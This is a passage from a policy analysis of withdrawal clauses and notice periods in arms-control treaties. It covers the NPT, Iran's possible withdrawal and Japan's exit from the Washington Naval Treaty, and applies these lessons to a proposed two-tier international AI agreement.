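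### What non-nuclear states wanted from the right to leave

West Germany and Italy did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for an unpredictable future while the nuclear powers made no matching promise to disarm. They worried that NATO might dissolve, and they wanted to keep the option of a joint European nuclear force. The exit clause was partly a concession to them. Each state would judge its own reasons for leaving, so they could assume that the end of NATO would free them from the treaty. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk named the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds for withdrawal.

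Other governments wanted the clause to cover more of the nuclear powers' conduct. Burma proposed that failure to pursue disarmament in good faith should be a ground for leaving. Nigeria wanted to let a state leave if the treaty's aims were being frustrated, or if a neighbour's refusal to join threatened the local balance of power. Canada objected that states might then delay ratification to see who else joined. In March 1968, Nigeria proposed a looser formula, "important international developments" that were likely to harm a country's national interests. Brazil, too, wanted the clause to cover events that had not happened yet.

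Egypt wanted a narrower right to withdraw. It argued that withdrawal should not be "a matter of absolute discretionary power" and should depend on another party violating the treaty or a third state supplying nuclear weapons to someone else.

None of these proposals changed the text. They shared the assumption that a state would leave because of something other states had done. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the negotiators gave little thought to a member leaving without such a cause. The negotiators designed Article X as a way out for a state that others had wronged or endangered, which helps explain why it has no check on a member in breach.

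### Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause

If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, supplies the default rules. Four of its articles matter here, and Finke quotes the main provisions of the first three:

- **Article 54** allows a state to withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- **Article 56** covers treaties that say nothing about ending or leaving. A member may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then it must give at least twelve months' notice.
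- **Article 62** allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach brought about.
- **Article 70** deals with the consequences. Unless the treaty says otherwise, a state that leaves is free of future duties, but its exit does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that already arose from carrying out the treaty.

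On paper, then, a treaty with no exit clause is close to permanent. This is an advantage in a two-tier agreement, where a junior member receives technology in return for restraint, because a member that left would be breaking the agreement and could not claim to be using a right under it. If the NPT had lacked an exit clause, governments that hesitated to punish North Korea for using a treaty right would not have had that excuse.

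The disadvantage is that fewer states may join, and those that do may promise less. For a full discussion of withdrawal terms as an incentive to take part, Finke refers readers to Koremenos and Nau's (2010) study of 86 international agreements. On this explanation, a government that cannot foresee how a treaty will work out accepts stricter duties if it knows it can leave. West Germany and Italy fit the pattern well, as does the American insistence on a withdrawal clause that would satisfy the Senate.

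Forbidding withdrawal also does not keep a determined state in an agreement. Finke argues that a member left with too little sovereignty under an agreement becomes more likely to violate it. The other members might then learn of its departure from satellite images, whereas with an exit clause they would have received a dated letter giving its reasons.

### Letting each state judge for itself

No court or police force can hold a state in a treaty, so a self-judging clause leaves the decision to the departing government but requires it to announce its plans, wait, and explain itself. Nielsen and Simpson point out that a written statement of reasons makes an illegitimate withdrawal more visible and allows a quicker, more specific diplomatic response. The clause also protects junior members, who do not have to persuade the privileged tier that their security is at risk.

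In practice, very general reasons can be enough. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, under a clause essentially identical to Article X(1), President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue" states, and that the world had changed since 1972. Joyner observes that these reasons named no specific extraordinary event, yet no state, including Russia, disputed their validity. He treats this as precedent for reading the NPT as self-judging.

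Bunn and Timerbaev reply that the ABM Treaty had only two parties, which were negotiating over its replacement, and that its exit clause gave the Security Council no role. The distinction is sound, but it would be more convincing if the United States had kept to a narrow reading of the NPT's own exit clause. At the 2005 review conference, an American official described withdrawal as a "sovereign right", which Bunn and Timerbaev consider inconsistent with the American position during the NPT negotiations.

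### Listing the grounds, or asking a council

If a treaty lists the permitted grounds for withdrawal, other governments can check a state's reasons for leaving against facts. They can establish whether "another party has conducted a test" more objectively than whether a state's "supreme interests are in jeopardy". Drafters can also leave out grounds they don't want to allow. Omitting demands for inspection, for example, would have ruled out one of North Korea's reasons in 1993. Like Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the list could exclude any event caused by the withdrawing state's own breach.

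Drafters cannot list every event that might justify leaving, and if they add a general clause to cover the rest, as Nigeria did with "any other extraordinary events", the specific grounds no longer restrict anyone. A list also does little to limit withdrawal unless someone other than the leaver decides whether a listed event has happened. Otherwise, a government that wants to leave can assert that a rival has cheated, just as it could under a self-judging clause.

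Approval by a council solves that problem because it is the only option that lets anyone refuse an exit. It suits an agreement whose members believe that one departure would endanger all of them. A council could also deal with the complaint and so remove the reason for leaving. But the privileged tier is likely to dominate any council it helps to design, and a junior member with a complaint against that tier would have to ask it for permission to leave. Excluding the accused states from the vote would help. The conference in the 1962 draft was a milder version that could assess a situation but had no stated power to forbid an exit.

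### Iran, a member whose nuclear sites came under attack

Anyone who wants to bar exit has to consider Iran, a party to the NPT since 1970. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance with its non-proliferation obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked the next day, the United States joined in, and over twelve days they struck several nuclear sites. They attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, hitting nuclear facilities among other targets. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the IAEA has had no access to key facilities since the first attack. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the 60 days set for reaching a final agreement ran out on 17 August, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on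 NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

#### Where the bills stand

On 20 September 2026 Iranian lawmakers were pressing for a bill to withdraw from the NPT, which they had submitted to parliament's presiding board (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). Its sponsor, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, asked for the most urgent procedure. He argued that after two rounds of attacks membership brought Iran only harm, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026). Nine days later a deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said parliament would consider a withdrawal proposal (Israel National News, *Iranian official*, 2026).

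RIA Novosti reported that by 23 November several bills were on parliament's register, and that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, had said members would act urgently once the country's leaders agreed. The same day the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said Iran had not decided to withdraw, according to Sputnik (2026), another Russian state outlet. So in late November no bill had become law and Iran was still a member of the treaty.

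The decision rests with officials above parliament, who have sent mixed signals. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, told Al Jazeera in September that the choice would depend on American behaviour and that Iran still observed the late Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons. He has also said that Iran might leave if the attacks resumed. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of Azizi's committee, said that higher officials had ruled out withdrawal. He thinks Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, because announcing an exit earlier would hurt the country without protecting it. For now, Iran gains more from using the bills as a threat than it would from acting on them.

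#### Iran's argument and the reply

Iran argues that it complied with the treaty and that the treaty did not protect it. In October, in remarks carried by Sputnik's Persian service, Baghaei said Iran had been a fully compliant member since 1970 but had suffered a military attack and the assassination of its scientists. Some of Iran's complaints predate the war. Writing before 2025, Joyner recorded its complaints about sanctions, cyberattacks on nuclear plants, the killing of scientists and the denial of peaceful nuclear benefits. He thought these reasons were at least as compelling as the American ones for leaving the ABM Treaty. Air strikes on nuclear sites make the case considerably stronger. Few events are more extraordinary, and the strikes concern the treaty's subject matter much more directly than the military exercise North Korea cited in 1993.

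The reply is that Iran's non-compliance came first. The Board made its finding before the first strike, and in September 2026 it passed another resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council. In October the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's envoy to the agency, Reza Najafi, answered in November that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect.

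The order of events supports each side on a different point. The finding of 12 June 2025 refutes the claim of full compliance, and the attacks cannot explain a breach that the Board identified before they began. But inspectors lost access to the key sites after the bombing started, so Najafi has a point about the cause for that period, even if the duty to admit inspectors remains. A state that has already breached a treaty can also have good reason to fear for its survival.

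#### What each kind of clause would do

Under Article X(1), Iran could give notice of withdrawal, and the strikes would meet the grounds on a natural reading. If the treaty had no exit clause, Iran would have to rely on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. It would probably fail, because its duties not to build weapons and to accept inspection are the same as before the war, although inspections are now harder to carry out.

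The grounds in the 1962 draft would not clearly have helped Iran either. They covered violations by other parties and nuclear explosions by states outside the treaty. Israel is not a party to the NPT, and the treaty does not expressly forbid attacks on nuclear sites. A list of grounds that looked sensible in 1962 might therefore have left out the most serious complaint a junior member has had in more than half a century. Requiring Security Council approval to withdraw would be worse for Iran, since the United States took part in the attacks and holds a veto.

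The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members, has a supreme-interests clause in Article 17. But a withdrawing state that is party to an armed conflict when its notice period ends remains bound until it is no longer in one. The rule keeps states from abandoning the ban in the middle of a war, when the temptation to acquire nuclear weapons is greatest. No state has used the article, according to Finke, so its effect is unknown. If the same rule applied to Iran, it would stop a country under attack from leaving and allow the attackers to keep it bound by prolonging the conflict. There would also be a dispute over whether the present lull counts as the end of the war. A fairer version would exempt a state that had been attacked, but somebody would have to decide which state was the victim.

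Barring exit would also achieve less than its supporters might hope. Iran is a member, and inspectors still cannot get into the key sites. On 18 November Grossi said he did not know where Iran's uranium was or what condition it was in, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026). Iran's leaving would end the legal claim to inspect under its NPT safeguards agreement. That claim matters because it gives other governments a common standard for judging Iran's conduct and a basis for sending inspectors back after the war. But a state can withhold the practical benefits of its membership by refusing inspection, without giving notice of withdrawal.

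### What might count as an extraordinary event in an AI agreement

An AI agreement with a joint lab and caps on national developers would raise the same questions about grounds for leaving. Three events seem serious enough to consider as grounds.

#### An outsider nears the frontier

Finke considers an agreement among the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. Finke includes a right to withdraw for extraordinary events largely because a state outside the agreement might be able to build frontier AI. In the scenario Finke treats as representative, an outsider that was well behind buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build the data centres. Members that kept to the cap could then lose their lead. If no such outsider existed, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

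Finke also thinks this scenario might satisfy Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which would let members leave even if the agreement had no exit clause. That is doubtful, because Article 62 applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee. An outsider catching up is one of the first dangers negotiators would discuss, and the record would count against any member that later called it unforeseen. Negotiators who want it to be a ground for leaving should write it into the agreement.

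One merit of listing this ground is that members can observe much of it. Large chip purchases and construction sites are hard to hide, so the clause could refer to an outsider's capacity to train a model above the cap. More efficient training methods are harder to see, and they could let an outsider reach the frontier with fewer chips.

But a joint lab weakens the argument for exit. Finke's members are all under the cap, so an outsider that reaches the cap has caught up with them. In a two-tier agreement, the joint lab is already above the cap and can respond on behalf of everyone. Members could also vote to raise the cap. A junior member would need to leave only if the lab refused to share its protection or the vote failed.

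#### The top tier breaks its promises

Finke's test leaves out the complaint junior members are most likely to have, which is that they did not receive what they were promised for accepting a cap. The promise might be access to the joint lab's models, a share of the revenue, or a commitment that the lab will not use its systems against members. If the lab breaks it, the junior member has given up its own development for nothing.

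If the NPT had made failure to disarm in good faith a ground for leaving, as Burma proposed in the 1960s, non-nuclear members could have invoked it for decades. When the top tier's promise is vague and other members may leave if it is broken, they can leave at any time. A precise promise avoids this because an outside auditor can check whether it was kept. An invented example is "Members receive access to each new model within 90 days of its first internal use."

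Exit need not be the first remedy. Nielsen and Simpson note that under a separate principle of general treaty law, one side's failure to perform can release the other. An AI agreement could adapt this principle by raising a junior member's cap in steps while the joint lab is in default. The junior member would get compensation without having to leave, and monitoring of its data centres would continue.

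#### An attack on a member's data centres

Iran's experience makes it hard to refuse this ground for leaving. A capped member would disclose its large data centres so that others could monitor them, and that information would also help an attacker choose targets. Governments will be slower to disclose if the agreement offers them nothing after an attack, not even the right to reconsider their membership.

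Governments could also abuse this ground. Hackers probe large computer systems constantly, so if the clause covered any cyberattack, a government could invoke it at any time. It would have to specify physical destruction or a loss of computing capacity above some threshold. The source of a cyberattack is also often uncertain, and a government could stage one against itself. The clause could therefore depend on the damage, which inspectors can measure, and leave responsibility to a separate inquiry. Chips that survived the attack would have to be recounted, for the same reason that Grossi wants to know where Iran's uranium is.

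### Should an AI agreement allow exit at all?

The argument against any right to leave is that if the members believe uncontrolled AI development puts all of humanity at risk, one state's supreme interests cannot be the only ones that count. A departure would put pressure on the remaining members to abandon their own limits, and even threatening to leave would give a junior member leverage over the others. Finke also points to the controversial use of exit clauses in the NPT and the ABM Treaty, and to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships.

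The naval treaty is weak evidence for leaving out an exit clause, because it had one. After a fixed term, any member could end the treaty for everyone by giving notice, without stating a reason, and Japan did so. At most, the treaty supports a period with no exit followed by a date on which members may reconsider.

The argument for a right to leave is that governments are unlikely to sign without one. Finke expects governments' views of AI's risks and benefits to change faster than their views in other policy areas, which makes a permanent promise unusually hard to give. Finke also assumes that members cannot shut down one another's data centres, so they would keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations. A ban on exit would then depend on the same concern for reputation as the cap itself. It would do little to restrain a state already willing to damage its reputation, and it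 might deter cautious states from joining. The case for a ban would be stronger if members could halt one another's training runs by technical means, because they could then enforce it to some extent.

A fixed term can reduce the need for the exit clause, since a dissatisfied government can wait for the end date instead of withdrawing. Finke proposes that the agreement end after five years unless the members accept conditions for relaxing the cap or extend it by two more years. However, developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend the final years preparing for a race.

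The record supports keeping a right to leave in a two-tier agreement but attaching different terms to different grounds. An independent panel would rule on whether a listed event had occurred, but could not forbid an exit. A member could leave on lighter terms once the panel confirmed that its data centres had been bombed or that the joint lab had denied it promised access. A member that relied only on its own view of its supreme interests could also leave, but with longer notice and heavier exit duties. Such a panel could have confirmed the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without excusing Iran's earlier non-compliance, and would not have needed the consent of the attacking states for either finding.

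## Setting the notice period

A notice period gives the other members time to settle the leaver's complaint, agree on penalties or build up their own capabilities. The time they need depends on how quickly they can act and how quickly the leaver could reach the forbidden capability.

### A test for any notice period

If the leaver complies until its exit takes effect, the others have the notice period plus its breakout time. They spend no time on detection, because the leaver has announced its plans. If the leaver is already cheating, they have only the breakout time that remains when they find out. Notice adds nothing in that case, because a state that has begun its dash is not waiting for the exit date. This gives two conditions:

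- for a leaver that complies, decision + action ≤ notice period + breakout time;
- for a leaver that cheats, detection + decision + action ≤ breakout time.

Suppose the other members need one month to detect a breakout, four to agree on a response and three to carry it out, and the leaver's breakout time is six months (all invented figures). If the leaver complies until its notice expires, the others don't need the month for detection, so one month's notice plus the six-month breakout time gives them the seven months they need. If the leaver cheats, they need eight months and have six, and no notice period can make up the difference. Even with instant detection they would be a month short, because agreeing on a response and carrying it out take seven months.

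The breakout time in the first condition is measured on the day of exit, after any lawful expansion during the notice period. A long notice period protects other members only while inspections continue. Without inspections, a state with a six-month breakout time could give twelve months' notice, start cheating the same day, and complete its breakout while still a member.

In North Korea's case, decision-making failed because the Security Council could not agree. Drafters can set deadlines for deciding, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, has done in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a member 36 hours to acknowledge a concern about its conduct and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days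 for an explanation under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft also requires a member to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for inspection. But that call needs a consensus of the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so on the draft's wording either could block an inspection of itself.

### Notice periods in existing treaties

The periods below come from the treaty texts and from the surveys by Finke and Scher and colleagues. (Finke's appendix gives six months for the NPT, but Article X(1) says three.)

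| Treaty | Notice | Related terms |
|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | Statement of reasons to the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Statement of reasons to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | Supreme-interests clause |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Ten-year term |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Unlimited duration |
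| START I (1991) | 6 months | Fifteen-year term |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | 1 year | |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year | No notice in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Longer if the leaver is in an armed conflict |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | No end before 31 December 1936; one notice ends the treaty for all |

Three months is short even for treaties in general. Finke places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's study, so roughly seven in ten set a longer period.

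The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, half as much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and START I, although its members need more time to respond. Those two treaties each bound two nuclear powers. If one left, the other could decide on a response by itself, and it already had an arsenal to rely on. When a junior member leaves the NPT, many governments have to agree on what to do. The nuclear ban treaty's twelve months would suit that task better, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, and its members may have accepted a long period partly because they do not expect to withdraw.

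### Japan's two years' notice, 1934 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty had the longest notice period in the table, and Japan, which had a lower cap than the United States and the British Empire, used it. Article IV (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No such ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. In exchange for its lower cap, Japan obtained a freeze on fortifications in much of the Pacific, which left an advancing American fleet without strong forward bases.

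Many Japanese admirals never accepted the ratio. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, Admiral Kanji Kato's faction demanded a fleet at least 70 per cent as strong as America's. The faction fought the London treaty of 1930, which extended the limits to smaller warships, and afterwards drove the treaties' supporters out of influential posts. Japan then began pressing for a "common upper limit", the same ceiling for the three largest navies.

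#### The notice

Article XXIII of the Washington Naval Treaty (FCDO, 1924) kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936, and after that until two years after one power gave notice to end it. The two years ran from the day the American government received the notice, and all the powers had to meet within a year of that day.

To leave the treaty at the earliest date, Japan had to give notice by the end of 1934. Its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, delivered the notice on 29 December. The formal letter, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), gave no reasons, and Article XXIII required none. In a separate message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. He denied any plan to enlarge the fleet and promised to work for a new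 treaty. According to *Japan to Act*, a newspaper report of the time on Papers Past, he also said Japan would discard half its navy if the other powers accepted a common maximum.

The American secretary of state replied the same day in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934). He acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty, and pointed out that this one remained in force until the end of 1936, which left two years for negotiation. American negotiators advised against punishing Japan for "something she has a legal right to do", according to a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Governments hesitated over North Korea for a similar reason 70 years later.

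#### What the others did with the time

The required conference opened in London on 9 December 1935, according to the Office of the Historian's *London Naval Conference, 1935*, so almost half the notice period had passed before all the powers met. Japan again asked for equality, in the form of a common upper limit. According to an American account reproduced by ibiblio, this meant changing the ratio from 5-5-3 to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5, and it ignored differences in the countries' needs and vulnerability. The American delegate, Davis, rejected the proposal, and the Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936.

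The remaining powers negotiated a replacement that limited the size and guns of individual ships. According to the text in Papers Past, it was due to start on 1 January 1937, the day after the old treaty ended, if all its signatories had ratified it by then. Its escape provisions let members depart from their declared building programmes three months after the first notification, a much shorter notice period than the old treaty's. Japan stayed out. It refused both a limit on battleship guns and an exchange of information about construction, according to headings in the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941*.

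The United States had begun to rearm before the notice. In 1934 President Franklin D. Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships and more than a thousand aircraft over eight years. Britain relied on its base at Singapore and a fleet it planned to send there. According to the Naval Institute's history, leaders in both countries were sure they could win an arms race, and *The Washington Post* saw "no cause for excitement" in the walkout.

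#### What Japan did with it

Japan prepared to build ships that the treaty would have forbidden. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018) traces the design of the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built, to the early 1930s. The treaty restricted building and acquiring ships but not designing them. After extensive changes to the shipyards, workers laid the first keel on 4 November 1937 (Weapons and Warfare, *Yamato 1941 Part I*, 2020), ten months after the treaty ended. The *Yamato* carried 18.1-inch guns and entered service in December 1941, a week after the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to North-West University's *Origin of Yamato*.

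Other governments had warning of Japan's plans. According to NavWeaps, a naval history site, the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported designs of 45,000 to 55,000 tons in 1936. He also quoted secret testimony in which Japan's navy minister looked forward to "freedom of action" in the "coming no-treaty period". *Secret Building*, a London press report of February 1936 archived by Papers Past, described Japanese plans to start surprise construction when the treaty ended. But British officials expected Japan to keep to at least part of the new agreement, and many believed that it could not afford a huge programme. American intelligence later underestimated the ships' size, putting them at 35,000 tons in October 1942. Aerial photographs in early 1944 led experts to estimate at least 60,000 tons, but the same experts called such a ship impractical.

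Almost seven years passed between Japan's notice of withdrawal and the *Yamato*'s entry into service. The notice period took up two of those years, and building the battleship took most of the rest. The other powers therefore had far longer to respond than any AI agreement is likely to provide. They made worthwhile use of the time by building ships and writing a new treaty, but they could not persuade Japan to accept less than naval equality, and they had no inspectors in its shipyards.

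Japan's notice also released the other members from the treaty's limits. The United States could now fortify its Pacific islands, and the British naval correspondent Hector Bywater, in Papers Past's *The Withdrawal*, expected the American building programme to produce the world's greatest navy by 1942. Releasing everyone when one member leaves discourages leaving, but it also lets one dissatisfied member abolish every limit. An AI agreement would do better to stay in force among the remaining members and require them to meet within weeks of a notice.

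### Four months or twelve

Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, based on how long an outsider that is catching up would need to build a data centre. According to figures Finke cites from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre for frontier AI takes 12 months, while the fastest completed so far took about four.

Suppose the outsider starts building on 1 January and a member gives notice the same day. With four months' notice, the member is free of the cap on 1 May, about when the outsider could first begin training. With twelve months' notice, the member might have to keep to the cap for eight months while the outsider trained larger models. Finke notes that the recommendation assumes build times will not fall and that members cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's growth. If members could predict that growth,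 they could give notice earlier, and a longer notice period would do less harm.

Scher and colleagues ask for twelve months' notice because they fear that if one country withdraws to race towards superintelligence, others might follow. They want barriers to withdrawal and enough time for the departing country to give up its means of breakout. Their draft can include a long notice period because it lets the coalition act against any state that tries to build superintelligence, including one that never joined, so a member does not have to leave to protect itself from outsiders.

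A four-month notice period therefore protects a member threatened by an outsider, while extending it to twelve months protects the members who remain. In a two-tier agreement, protecting the remaining members should normally take priority, since the joint lab is already ahead of any outsider that has just reached the cap. Data-centre build times are also a poor guide to a junior member's breakout time. A capped developer may already own enough chips for a forbidden training run, and would then need only enough time to prepare and complete it. The remaining members would then have to fit most of their response inside the notice period.

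An agreement could require twelve months' notice from a member that relies on its own judgment of its supreme interests, and four months' notice once the independent panel has confirmed a listed event. A government that feels endangered may still break the cap at once rather than wait a year. The shorter period gives it a lawful alternative if its complaint is sound.

### When breakout time shrinks

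A notice period that is long enough when governments sign may be too short a few years later. Gan explains why, using a model of a pause between a leader and a follower, and calculates when such a pause stops being worth keeping.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up the leader's methods. In the model, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stops, there is less left to copy as the follower gets closer, and its own slower research has to do the rest. That is why it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. With a constant research speed *a*, an initial gap *G* and a diffusion rate *δ*, the catch-up time is

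*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

In the full model, research speeds up as computing power grows, but quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research. The follower's stock of chips quadruples every year, so its research capacity doubles every year. That growth cuts its catch-up time to 5.74 months after two years of pause.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower from cheating. Each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a successful secret breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A cheat that the other side catches in time ends up in the open race. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

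2.5 ≥ 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be at least 32 per cent. The less time there is to catch the cheat, the more intensive the monitoring has to be to reach that figure.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. At the assumed price, this buys at most 0.0556 expected findings a month. Deterrence requires 0.383 expected findings over the whole catch-up time, so catch-up time must be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, the critical window. It falls below that level at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would still be technically possible, but it would cost more than the pause was worth to either side.

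The date moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart its programme | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
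| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |

Each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement's life by about four months. Deterrence is a weaker standard than most governments would want, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says that some of the national values are not based on evidence. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in its baseline a leader that waited the full three years would be overtaken and still reach the final milestone first. Above all, Gan models secret advances between two states, not announced exits, so month 18.9 is not a deadline for a notice clause.

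The shrinking catch-up time does, however, reduce the benefit of a longer notice period. Suppose the follower announces its exit in month 12 and complies until it leaves, while the leader stays paused. With six months' notice, the follower leaves in month 18 and needs another 7.10 months to catch up, so the leader has 13.10 months from the announcement. With twelve months' notice, the follower leaves in month 24 and needs another 5.74 months, so the leader has 17.74. The extra six months of notice therefore give the leader only 4.64 more months. If the leader waits until the exit date to respond, the longer notice period is worse for it, because it then has 5.74 months to act instead of 7.10.

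A joint lab that kept advancing would be harder to catch up with than a paused leader, but a two-tier agreement should still allow its notice period to change. If breakout time falls by three months and the other parties cannot respond any faster, the notice period may have to grow by three months. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years and accept that this may be too slow. In Gan's baseline, the critical point would arrive about halfway to the first conference.

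### Preventing a banked notice

A few sentences in the exit clause would rule out North Korea's claim that one more day of notice was enough, for example:

> Withdrawal takes effect twelve months after the depositary receives the notice. If the member suspends or revokes its notice, the notice lapses. A later notice starts a new twelve-month period and must state the reasons for it.

Counting the notice period from the date the notice is received follows the Washington Naval Treaty and leaves no doubt about when the period starts. Requiring a new notice period for new reasons would have stopped North Korea from counting the days that ran in 1993 toward a withdrawal it justified with complaints from 2003.

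If suspending its withdrawal in June 1993 had meant restarting the full notice period, North Korea might have refused and left. The clause could therefore let the departing member and the other members agree to postpone the exit date once, by, say, 60 days. On the new date, the member would have to leave or revoke its notice. This would give negotiators more time without letting the member keep a right to leave overnight for years.

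The member should also remain fully bound until the exit takes effect. To discourage claims like North Korea's to a "unique status", the clause could count toward the notice period only the days on which inspectors have the access the agreement requires. North Korea refused inspectors four days after giving notice in 1993, so its notice period would have stopped running then. The rule would have denied North Korea a lawful exit date, and with it the argument that other governments were punishing the use of a treaty right, though it would not have gotten inspectors into Yongbyon.

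Members can avoid the notice period if the agreement lets them suspend their obligations. Under Article XXII of the Washington Naval Treaty (FCDO text), a power at war could suspend most of its duties if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. It had to notify the others but did not have to wait, and if the others could not agree on how to adjust the treaty, any of them could suspend its duties too. New START required three months' notice to withdraw, but in 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation instead, alleging American violations. An AI agreement should bar members from unilaterally suspending the cap or the monitoring of their data centres. If the drafters want an exception for a member under attack, the panel that confirms the attack could also set when the exception ends.

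## Holding a leaver to account for earlier violations

A state that leaves the NPT remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. Governments have repeated this principle in working papers since 2004 but have never agreed on who would investigate a state that gives notice of withdrawal, or what a violator would owe.

### What survives an exit

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, obligations that arose before a state left a treaty survive its exit. A violation creates such an obligation, because general international law requires a state that breaks a treaty to end the breach and repair the harm. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993, when it was still a member under every interpretation of its withdrawal. Its responsibility for the undeclared plutonium therefore does not depend on whether it left in January 2003, in April 2003 or never.

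The NPT gives no court or panel the power to hear a claim against a member, so nobody could rule on what this responsibility required of North Korea. The obvious remedy was for North Korea to declare the missing plutonium and open the two waste sites. But inspectors had never established how much was missing, and they would lose the right to find out once North Korea left the treaty. The Security Council could have ordered an inspection under the UN Charter, but in 2003 its permanent members could not agree even on a public statement.

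The principle also applies only to violators. A state that keeps every rule until it leaves owes nothing for its past conduct.

### The proposals of 2004 and 2005

Germany made the strictest proposal in April 2004, at a preparatory meeting for the 2005 review conference. It wanted members to agree that a state could not withdraw while it "is or is alleged to be" in non-compliance (quoted in Bunn and Rhinelander, *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, 2005). A bar that required a formal finding would have come too late for North Korea, which gave its first notice 20 days before the Board made one. Including allegations would have covered that case, but any government can make an allegation, and a hostile one could keep a rival in the treaty by repeating it.

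Others wanted a state to prove through inspections that it was in full compliance before it could withdraw. Bunn and Rhinelander report a milder proposal from a panel of former ministers and presidents appointed by the UN Secretary-General. The panel wanted every notice of withdrawal to prompt an immediate check on the state's compliance, ordered by the Security Council if necessary.

The European Union did not adopt the German bar. Its common position, the European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005), accepted that each member has a sovereign right to withdraw and asked the review conference to clarify the consequences. Its main points on accountability were:

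- a state remains liable for violations it committed before leaving;
- planning a withdrawal in order to build nuclear weapons violates the treaty's objectives;
- the depositaries should start consultations as soon as a state makes its intention known, taking into account the IAEA's view of its compliance;
- the Security Council should treat every notice as urgent, examine the stated reasons and consider a special inspection.

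The European Union would also have started the three months only when written notice went to all members and the Council's president, with no credit for earlier declarations. Under that rule, North Korea could not have left before April 2003. A special inspection would have revived the demand for access to the waste sites. North Korea, which had expelled the inspectors two weeks before the announcement, would almost certainly have refused. But if the Council had ordered the inspection, refusing would have meant defying a decision that bound North Korea whether or not it belonged to the NPT.

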